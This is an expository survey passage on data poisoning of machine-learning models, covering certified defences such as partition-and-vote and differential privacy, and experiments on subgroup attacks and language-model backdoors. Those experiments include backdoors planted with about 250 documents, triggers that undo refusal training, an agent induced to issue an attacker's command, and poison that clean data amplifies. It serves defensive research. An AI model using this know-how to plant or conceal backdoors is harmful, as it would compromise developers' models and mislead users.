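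These examples do stand out if the learner examines each direction separately, because the poison raises the variance along its direction from 1 to about 100. A filtering algorithm finds the direction with the greatest variance, removes the examples furthest out along it, and repeats until no direction has more variance than genuine data could plausibly have. If it stops once every variance is at most 2, poison concentrated at one point can shift the mean by only about 0.1. More generally, the possible shift grows with √ε and does not depend on the number of features. The algorithm needs a known limit on the variance of genuine data and enough examples to estimate the variance in every direction.

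The same idea applies to gradient descent. A learner can replace the average gradient of a batch with a robust estimate or, more simply, shorten every gradient longer than some length C to length C. With shortening, replacing one of the b examples in a batch changes the average by at most 2C/b. These changes can still accumulate over many steps, and shortening gradients also reduces the influence of unusual genuine examples.

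Steinhardt and colleagues point out that theorems on robust estimation apply to particular algorithms, some quite complicated, and that these theorems describe how the error scales but don't give useful numbers for a given dataset.

### Partition and vote

Deep Partition Aggregation, another defence, limits the influence of each example without trying to identify the poison. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed it in 2020. As in Hanneke and colleagues' method for targeted poisoning, the learner trains models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote. Even an extreme example can change only one vote, because each added example goes into only one part.

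Suppose 900 spam filters vote on a message, with 600 for "spam" and 300 for "legitimate". Each poisoned example can change at most one vote from "spam" to "legitimate", which reduces the lead of 300 by two. With 149 poisoned examples, "spam" still wins by at least 451 to 449, but 150 can produce a tie. In general, k poisoned examples cannot change the prediction if the lead is at least 2k + 1.

The company does not need a clean dataset to use this guarantee. Suppose it counts 600 votes against 300 after an attacker has added up to 149 messages. Removing those messages could not change the result, so the clean data would have given the same answer. Each message must be assigned to a part by its content, not its position in a list, because one insertion near the top of the list could move thousands of later messages into different parts. Replacing a message counts as a removal and an insertion,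 so it can affect two votes.

Splitting the training data into more parts provides more votes, so the defence can tolerate more poisoned messages, but each model is less accurate because it trains on less data. The defence therefore works best when each model needs little data. If a million messages are split into 900 parts, each part contains about 1,100 messages.

Wenxiao Wang, Levine and Feizi conjectured in 2022 that this trade-off applies to every learning method. They proposed that if a task takes at least m clean examples to learn, no learner with N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/m poisoned ones. They proved this for several problems but not in general. Partition and vote comes close to the conjectured limit, because it can train N/m adequate models, and an attacker has to change up to half of their votes.

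A simple case shows why the limit is plausible. Suppose one sender accounts for one message in m, and other senders' mail doesn't help to classify this sender's mail. It takes about m messages to get one from this sender, and N messages include about N/m of them. An attacker can outnumber these genuine messages by adding slightly more than N/m messages from the same sender with the wrong label. The conjecture also fits Hanneke and colleagues' result that the lowest error a learner can guarantee on chosen inputs is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the poison rate. That error is small only if ε is well below 1/d, and learning such a class takes roughly d examples.

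If the conjecture is true, adding more data of the same kind increases the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate but not the proportion, which remains about 1/m. Only a learner that needs fewer examples could tolerate a higher proportion.

### Stability and differential privacy

The stability parameter β also gives certificates against poisoning, because it limits how much replacing one example can change the loss on any input. With β = 0.0005, replacing 100 examples can raise the loss by at most 0.05, and replacing 1,000 can raise it by at most 0.5. Ordinary neural network training has no β small enough to give a useful certificate. Penalising large weights reduces β for some linear models, but it is not a dependable defence. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make a model more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit both the poisoned and the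 genuine examples.

Differential privacy imposes a kind of stability on randomised learners. It was originally meant to stop a model from revealing information about individuals in its training data. A learner has a privacy loss of c if replacing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most eᶜ. A common variant allows a small additional difference. Training usually achieves differential privacy by limiting the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the average.

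An attacker who replaces k examples can apply this factor k times, so the probability of an outcome grows by a factor of at most eᵏᶜ. Suppose a learner with c = 0.1 has a 1 per cent probability of producing a filter that misclassifies a particular message. This probability is at most 2.7 per cent after 10 replacements, 7.4 per cent after 20 and 20 per cent after 30. The correct label is guaranteed to remain the more probable one for up to 39 replacements. With c = 1, this is guaranteed for only up to three replacements.

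The guarantee weakens exponentially because it assumes that every poisoned example has the largest permitted effect, all in the same direction. A smaller c allows more poison but requires more noise, which lowers accuracy even if nobody attacks. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) reports that Ma and colleagues used differential privacy in 2019 to certify overall accuracy, and that later researchers tightened the analysis for several poisoned examples.

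### Random subsets and noise

Rose and Oprea's own method combines voting with noise. Each model trains on a small random sample of the data, and the learner may also add noise to the inputs, the labels and the message or image it has to classify.

Random sampling alone gives some protection. If 1 per cent of the data are poisoned and each model trains on 50 randomly drawn examples, about 60 per cent of models will train on no poisoned examples. In the worst case, the attacker controls the other 40 per cent. With two labels, a prediction is then safe if about 90 per cent of models agree on it.

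Adding noise helps if the attacker can alter each example only slightly, because it blurs the difference between the original and altered versions. A model whose sample includes some poisoned examples may then still vote correctly. On handwritten digits, adding noise gave much stronger certificates for small alterations, but the advantage almost disappeared when the permitted alteration was twice as large.

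Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs. In one test, the attacker could slightly alter both the training images and the image to be classified, but not the labels. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling gave no useful certificates at poison rates above 0.5 per cent. The new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent. This guarantee is weak, because a classifier that always answered "1" would be certified correct on about half the images. Adding noise to the labels improved on sampling alone only for tasks with two classes.

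### Bounding the whole training run

Abstract Gradient Training certifies a single model trained by gradient descent. For each weight, it keeps an interval containing every value the weight could reach under any permitted tampering. At each step, it calculates the range of possible gradients for every example in the batch, allows for the worst n changes, and moves both ends of each interval accordingly. After training, it certifies a prediction as stable if every combination of weights within the final intervals gives the same answer.

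The method typically adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training, but the intervals can be much too wide. They allow every weight to take its worst value at once, which may be impossible for any single attack. This excess width grows with each training step, so Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or short training to get useful guarantees.

Sosnin and colleagues calculated certificates against false labels on handwritten digits in seconds, after reducing each image to 32 numbers. Partition and vote took about 20 hours with 3,000 larger models, but its certificates were stronger at every number of false labels tested. On scans of the retina, Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a small network, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed a condition absent from the earlier training. If about 600 labels in each batch could be false, the guaranteed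 accuracy was no better than the network's accuracy before retraining.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, wrote the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The exact solution is the most damaging permitted attack, so the certificate cannot be improved. They applied this to linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On a two-class problem with 100 examples, the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour only if the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid limit on the damage, but not necessarily the tightest one. The guarantee holds only if the starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed.

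*Abstract Gradient Training* illustrates the trade-off between computing time and interval width in a small comparison, using a model with 10 parameters and one flipped label among 128. The intervals took 2.2 seconds to compute and had a total width of 340. The exact optimisation took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15.

Another way to certify a single network is to train it with a robust objective. Bennouna and colleagues' holistic loss, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, takes little more computation than adversarial training, but its guarantee covers average loss rather than individual predictions.

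### Certificates for language models

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied partition and vote to language models with 1 to 4 billion weights. Their certificates cover the fine-tuning data and assume that nobody poisoned the earlier training.

Generating text complicates the vote, because changing one token changes the context for all later ones. Ghitu and Wicker have all the models vote on a token, add the winner to the text and then vote on the next. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens. Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between preventing any change to the text and preventing a particular harmful output. Preventing a particular output is easier to guarantee, since the attacker has to collect enough votes for one specific alternative.

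The largest test used 50,000 examples of an assistant using software tools, divided into 500 parts of 100, with a separate model of 1 billion weights fine-tuned on each part. For the median request, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the assistant call a different valid tool. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 votes. The 500 models' vote selected the right tool in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though enough processors running in parallel could remove the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the guarantee for the median request fell to 163 examples.

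Certificates were weaker for training on human preferences, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless. Ghitu and Wicker split the training data into 20 parts, so even a unanimous vote withstands at most nine changes. The table shows how often they could certify the first token of the response.

| Model | Any change ruled out, 1 / 5 / 9 poisoned examples | Chosen unsafe token ruled out, 1 / 5 / 9 |
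|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | 95% / 70% / 46% | 100% / 99% / 55% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86% / 45% / 10% | 100% / 99% / 26% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 92% / 67% / 23% | 100% / 96% / 39% |

A voting rule with a run-off raised the rate of certification against any change to between 42 and 62 per cent for nine poisoned examples. With ordinary voting, the certified part of the text was only about six tokens long for one poisoned example and averaged less than one token for nine.

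Voting may protect against real attacks much larger than the certified amount. When Ghitu and Wicker ran an existing attack that altered 10 per cent of the preference data, it succeeded against one model 49 per cent of the time without voting and 6 per cent with it. The certificate gives no guarantee at that level, because the attacker could have poisoned all 20 parts.

Extending these certificates to pre-training would mean training hundreds of language models from scratch, each on a separate collection of text. The total amount of text processed need not increase, but each model would learn from only a small fraction of it.

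### The cost on rare cases

If a prediction is certified not to change when any one training example is removed, it cannot depend on any single example. In 2020 Vitaly Feldman argued that accurate learning sometimes requires such dependence. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare types of input that together make up a large share of the total, so a training set contains many examples that are the only ones of their type.

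Suppose that 2,000 of the company's 10,000 training messages are each the only example of their type, and that each of these types accounts for about one in 10,000 future messages. Together these types make up 20 per cent of future mail. If their labels cannot be inferred from other messages, a filter that ignores single examples has to guess and gets about half of this mail wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points. A filter that memorises the single examples can classify nearly all of this mail correctly.

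The harm from ignoring single examples depends on how common their types really are. If most were flukes that would hardly ever recur, the harm would be small. When the distribution of types has a long tail, the learner cannot distinguish these flukes from the types that will recur, so the best policy is to fit them all. A poisoned example may look just like the only genuine example of a rare type, and a learner that fits every such example will fit the poison too.

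Certified methods lose accuracy on cases represented by a single training example. In partition and vote, that example affects only one model, and the others outvote it. Differential privacy hides the example's effect in noise. Accuracy can also fall for groups with more than one example. If 1 per cent of the training messages are in Portuguese and each part contains 100 messages, over a third of the models are trained on no Portuguese messages.

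Pre-training can reduce this drawback. A model that already handles Portuguese may need only a few examples to learn what counts as spam, which leaves fewer cases where the label depends on a single example. Ghitu and Wicker's models could learn from 100 examples each because they started from a model pre-trained on a large body of text. But all 500 models shared that starting point, so poison in the pre-training data could influence every vote.

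## Controlled poisoning experiments

The theorems are too loose to predict how many poisoned examples would compromise a particular large network, but researchers can measure the number by experiment. They create poisoned examples, mix a known amount into clean data, train a model on the mixture and compare it with a model trained only on clean data.

### Poisoning one subgroup

An attacker may try to make a model fail on one kind of input, such as all mail from one region. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, called this a subpopulation attack. Their attacker can add training examples but cannot see the training set or change inputs when the model is in use. The attacker also has separate data from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a similar model. In the simplest version, the attacker mislabels examples of the subgroup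 from this separate data and adds them to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues measured the rise in error on new members of the subgroup (target damage) and on all other inputs (collateral damage).

On CIFAR-10, with a training set of 25,000 images, 126 poisoned images (about 0.5 per cent) produced an error of 74 per cent on one subgroup, while accuracy on other images stayed close to that of a clean model. On a gender-prediction task with a training set of 7,000 face photographs, 29 poisoned images (about 0.4 per cent) raised the error on one subgroup by 50 per cent.

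Poisoning did less damage to most subgroups than to these two. In one test on the photographs, Jagielski and colleagues defined subgroups by recorded attributes such as age and race, and added half as many poisoned images as the targeted subgroup had members. The error rose by 40 percentage points in the worst-hit subgroup, but by an average of 9 points across the five worst-hit and 5 points across the ten worst-hit.

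The attack worked better when a neural network defined the subgroups. The average damage in the five worst-hit groups was 33 points when Jagielski and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images by the activity in a late layer of a network, compared with 19 points when they grouped them by raw pixels. A likely reason is that a network tends to classify images alike if it represents them alike, so false labels on some members of such a group affect its predictions on the rest.

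Like other failures on rare inputs, an attack of this kind has little effect on the average error. If a subgroup makes up 1 per cent of inputs, an error rate of 74 per cent on it adds 0.74 points to the overall error, which is less than the margin of error of a test on 10,000 examples. At a poison rate of 0.5 per cent, the limit on average damage for the 0–1 loss allows the overall error to rise by about 0.5 points. If that rise fell entirely on this subgroup, the subgroup's error could rise by 50 points.

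Jagielski and colleagues had limited success with existing defences, including those that discard examples with a high loss and those that detect outliers in a network's internal representation. The poisoned examples resemble the genuine data because they are ordinary members of the subgroup, but wrongly labelled. The researchers also proved that learners that base each prediction on similar training examples, such as nearest-neighbour methods, are inherently vulnerable.

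### Model size and subgroup attacks

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, tested whether larger models are more susceptible to these attacks. They ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on the Adult census data, online comments labelled as toxic or not, and photographs of celebrities. The attacker flipped the labels on part of a subgroup's training examples. When two thirds of the labels were false, the attack did on average 89 per cent more damage to the largest model than to the smallest on the census data, 45 per cent more on the comments and 22 per cent more on the photographs. When half were false, the differences were 82, 27 and 0 per cent.

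Most of the effect of model size came from medium-sized subgroups. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on the comments, in percentage points, when two thirds of the subgroup's labels were false. The four models are versions of BERT, a language model from Google, listed in order of size.

| Subgroup's training examples | BERT Tiny | BERT Small | BERT Medium | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
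| Fewer than 200 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| 200 to 5,000 | 27 | 52 | 61 | 58 |
| More than 5,000 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 83 |

In a subgroup of 314 non-toxic comments concerning Buddhists, BERT Tiny lost 2 points and BERT Medium lost 82.

Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a larger model's ability to treat a subgroup separately from similar data. If two thirds of the subgroup's labels are false, a model that fits the subgroup separately will learn the false label. A smaller model has to apply much the same rule to the subgroup and to similar comments outside it, and the correct labels on those comments keep it accurate. In a demonstration with points on a plane, the poison barely moved the boundary of a logistic regression, but a network with 300 hidden units bent its boundary around the poisoned group. The flexibility that lowers a model's approximation error also lets it fit the poison, much as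 the capacity to memorise lets it learn a backdoor.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that very small subgroups defined by such attributes are hard to poison. However, they set the number of false labels in proportion to the size of the subgroup, so the smallest subgroups also received the fewest false labels, with at most 67 for a subgroup of 100 comments. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of subgroup size from that of the number of false labels. The difference from the CIFAR-10 result may also arise because examples that share a recorded attribute need not have similar representations in a network.

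Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and others, which found that larger language models were generally more vulnerable to backdoors, except for Google's Gemma 2 family.

### 250 documents

Simple models can also learn backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports on classifiers such as logistic regression and random forests, trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The trigger worked on 97 to 100 per cent of inputs in every condition. Accuracy on clean images fell most at a poison rate of 20 per cent, by 3.3 points.

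It would be hard to poison 20 per cent of the text used to train a large language model. Even 0.1 per cent, which earlier research on pre-training assumed, would be 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion. If attackers must poison a fixed share of the data, larger training sets make large models safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each version with three random seeds, making 72 models in total.

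The backdoor was meant to make the model produce meaningless text after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is then noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

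| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them from the backdoor. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes. Halfway through, for example, every model had processed about half of the poisoned documents, and they responded to the trigger to a similar degree, especially when there were 500 poisoned documents in total.

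Manoj and Blum's theorem predicts this pattern for a trigger that never occurs in genuine data, but it does not explain why so few poisoned examples are enough. For the larger networks, its formula would give a figure in the billions, whereas in the experiments somewhere between 100 and 250 were enough at every size.

The theorem also assumes that the model fits all the poison, although fitting so few documents barely lowers the average loss. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If learning the backdoor reduced the log loss by 10 on each token, the average loss over 260 billion tokens would fall by only 0.000016. Gradient descent learned the backdoor anyway, probably because nothing in the clean text conflicted with it. Halder and colleagues found that the average loss on clean text grows with the poison rate, which is compatible with this result because that loss doesn't measure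 whether the model learned the backdoor.

### Concentration, clean training and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues ran experiments that took less compute to find out what else affects the attack's success. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, adding poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. At every poison rate they tried, from 0.1 to 5 per cent, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

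The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning requires a certain number of separate training steps with poison, and that a higher concentration spreads the same number of examples over fewer steps. An attacker who scatters documents across the web would rarely have several in one batch.

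Souly and colleagues trained several poisoned models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100 per cent. It fell at different speeds depending on how they had originally mixed in the poison. With only three such mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

The number of poisoned examples also determined whether attacks succeeded in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples in which the assistant refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. *SilentCall*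 (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that uses software tools. Whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, and no attack succeeded with fewer than 750.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and their largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models have. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

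### More complex behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through these later stages. They pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poison, and then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command. The table shows the success rate after all the clean training.

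| Weights | Trigger is ordinary text | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models were trained on the same amounts of clean data and poison, so the differences point to an effect of model size. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more clean text. They note that the larger models' greater susceptibility to poison may have cancelled out any small protective effect of the extra text.

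Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of post-training, 91.3 per cent after the second and 92.7 per cent after the third. The success rate was low immediately after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so a test at that point would have underestimated the threat. General benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor either, since the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent.

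These experiments also show that 250 documents are not always enough. With the rare string as the trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the largest model to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the data. The attack then succeeded on 1.4 per cent of prompts. It succeeded on 0.8 per cent with 20 times as much poison, and on 20 per cent with 200 times as much. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the lower success rate at the middle dose may be due to chance.

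Because the dataset stayed the same size, reducing the number of poisoned examples also reduced their share of the data, so the experiment doesn't test which of the two matters. It does show that an attacker can need many more poisoned examples when the behaviour is more complex, the trigger is less effective or the model has gone through post-training.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

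Clean data can dilute the poison, but it can also increase its effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which poison had little effect until the researchers added clean data.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a language model with 8 billion weights to reply only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. These lists were the poison. The clean data were lists that the same model wrote for other users without the instruction. None of the lists contained any German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists and asked it ordinary questions.

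Earlier research had found that a model can pick up another model's traits from such unrelated data if both start from the same weights, an effect called subliminal learning. Here, the effect depended on the clean lists.

| Fine-tuning data | German replies to prompts with the name Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same, with as many training steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
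| Up to 20 times as many poisoned lists | at most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The model trained on the mixture never replied in German without the name. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate of German replies was zero when none were poisoned, 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were, and zero when all were. Removing the names from the training data eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried.

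The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poison was 600 requests from Michael to name a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. After training on these alone, the model wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1 per cent of its replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, raised the figure to 71.9 per cent.

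A simple image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues took handwritten digits from 0 to 4, added a white patch as the trigger and labelled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. After training with 500 poisoned digits, the network classified 9.8 per cent of new patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5 per cent. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent.

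In this experiment, the patch nearly always worked on new digits from 0 to 4, with or without the clean data, so the poison was harmful by itself. The clean digits extended the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a small model based on ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. One of its two features represents the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other represents the trigger. Let u be the coefficient of the task feature and v that of the trigger feature.

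Each of the k poisoned examples contains both features and has the trait, so the prediction u + v should be 1. Each of the m clean examples contains only the task and lacks the trait, so the prediction u should be 0. With penalties a and c on the two coefficients, training minimises

k(1 − u − v)² + m·u² + a·u² + c·v²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

(a + m)·u = c·v = k(1 − u − v)

The first equation gives u = c·v/(a + m). Substituting this into the second gives

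v = 1 / [1 + c/k + c/(a + m)]

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so v is the strength of the backdoor.

The penalty c is assumed to be much larger than a. The task shapes the whole request and reply, whereas the trigger is a single name, so a smaller coefficient on the task produces the same change in the output. The table uses Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

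| Clean examples | Task coefficient u | Trigger coefficient v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

With poison alone, any u and v that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Among these solutions, the penalty favours one that assigns nearly all of the trait to the task, where it has no effect on ordinary questions. Because the two features always occur together in the poison, v cannot exceed a/(a + c), about 0.03, however much poison is added. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which forces u towards zero and leaves only the trigger to account for the poison.

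The formula also agrees with other findings. Clean data that are less similar to the poison count as fewer than m examples, and unrelated data count as none. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and replies, the German replies disappeared. For a fixed total of 30,000 examples, v peaks when about half are poisoned, compared with 30 per cent in the experiment, and is low when nearly all are poisoned or nearly all are clean.

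If clean data are plentiful, v approaches 1/(1 + c/k), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. This might be why extra clean text made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Their pre-training data already contained an enormous amount of text without the trigger, and their fine-tuning sets contained equal numbers of poisoned harmful requests with the trigger and refused harmful requests without it.

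The regression leaves several results unexplained. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned to reply in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, it never learned to, even when clean lists were mixed in. Adding clean lists also weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned list. Yet Souly and colleagues' largest runs had only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so most batches had none, and the models still learned the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

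Clean data can also weaken the effect of poison. Clarke and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr, who found in 2023 that poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the data on human preferences did not produce a backdoor that worked on any request. They also cite a study of subliminal learning by Schrodi and others, in which transmission of a trait nearly stopped when a quarter of the data came from a model without it. When no trigger distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones, the two compete directly, and the share of each matters.

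### Testing data in isolation

Suppose a company buys 5,000 training examples and fine-tunes a trial model on them to check that they are safe. If the examples are like Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists, the trial model will never reply in German, even to someone called Michael. The company then adds the examples to 100,000 similar ones of its own, and the model it trains on the combined set has a backdoor. Reading the purchased examples would not have revealed the poisoning, because they contain only ordinary requests and lists of numbers.

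The company is more likely to find the backdoor if it trains the trial model on the purchased examples together with the data they will join. Even then, the backdoor appears only if the test prompts contain the trigger. The company can look for possible triggers by listing features that are common in the purchased examples but absent from the rest of the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

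The same problem could arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of these has an unwanted trait, its outputs could act as the poison and its subject area as the trigger, while the outputs of the other models provide the contrast. The new model might then show the trait only in that subject area. Clarke and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiments used data they had constructed themselves. Apart from the image classifier, they tested only the fine-tuning of two language models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. It is unknown whether the effect also occurs in pre-training.

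## Evidence from data and systems in use

In a controlled experiment, researchers decide how far the training data differ from the data the model is used on, and how much of the training data to poison. With a system already in use, they have to find out both afterwards. This is fairly easy for distribution shift, because anyone with labelled examples from a new place can test the model on them. There is much less evidence on poisoning. Researchers have measured how much of some large datasets outsiders could alter, but reports of real attempts seldom establish that a model changed.

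### A second test set for ImageNet

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution can miss it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers on the same platform to check the labels under the original instructions. They ran published models on 10,000 of these new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 per cent, and across all models accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

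Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Repeated use of the original test images does not seem to explain them either. Developers had tuned their models against those images for years, which breaks the condition that nobody has used the test data to select the model. If this had caused the drops, later models should have lost the most, having been tuned more. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones.

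Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. If they are right, the total variation bound implies that the two distributions were at least about 0.11 apart, although the researchers had done their best to match them.

### Shifts between hospitals, regions and users

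In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. They trained models by ERM and compared the models' accuracy on shifted data with a reference figure. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Task | Data affected by the shift | Reference accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
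| Detecting wheat heads in photographs | Fields in other regions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing Python code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Recognising toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The reference accuracies were not all measured in the same way. For wheat and land use, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the test distribution and tested both models on that distribution, so the gap between them comes from the shift between training and test data. For the tumour slides, the reference is accuracy on other slides from the training hospitals. Slides from a new hospital may be harder for any model to classify, so some of the 23-point drop may reflect harder slides rather than a mismatch between training and use. Accuracy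 at the new hospital also varied considerably from one training run to the next.

On the comments, a model that was right 92 per cent of the time overall was right only 56 per cent of the time on the group it handled worst.

WILDS can't be used to estimate how common such drops are, because a dataset had to show a large drop to be included. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues examined and left out other real shifts that did little harm, such as changes of place when recognising objects on the road and changes of product category when judging the sentiment of reviews.

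### Specialised methods against plain ERM

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues tested three methods that use information about where each training example came from, such as the hospital or region. The first minimises the error on the worst group, as in distributionally robust optimisation. The second, CORAL, trains the network to represent data from all sources similarly. The third, invariant risk minimisation, searches for features on which the same classifier is best for every source. On the toxic comments, the worst-group method raised accuracy from 56 to 70 per cent. On the other datasets, the three methods mostly did no better than ERM and sometimes did much worse. At the new hospital they scored between 60 and 68 per cent, compared with 70 for ERM.

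Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers tested on an unseen kind of picture, such as sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Their carefully tuned ERM beat the best published results on four standard benchmarks by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. Part of this advantage came from a larger network and more varied versions of the training images, so they also ran ERM and eight other methods under the same conditions, training 45,900 networks in all. ERM still matched or beat the other methods.

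They blamed much of the earlier confusion on how researchers chose settings. A developer normally tunes a method on held-out data from the distribution of use, but here no such data exist. Some researchers did not explain how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data. Choosing settings without examples from P requires an assumption about how P and P′ are related, just as choosing a model does.

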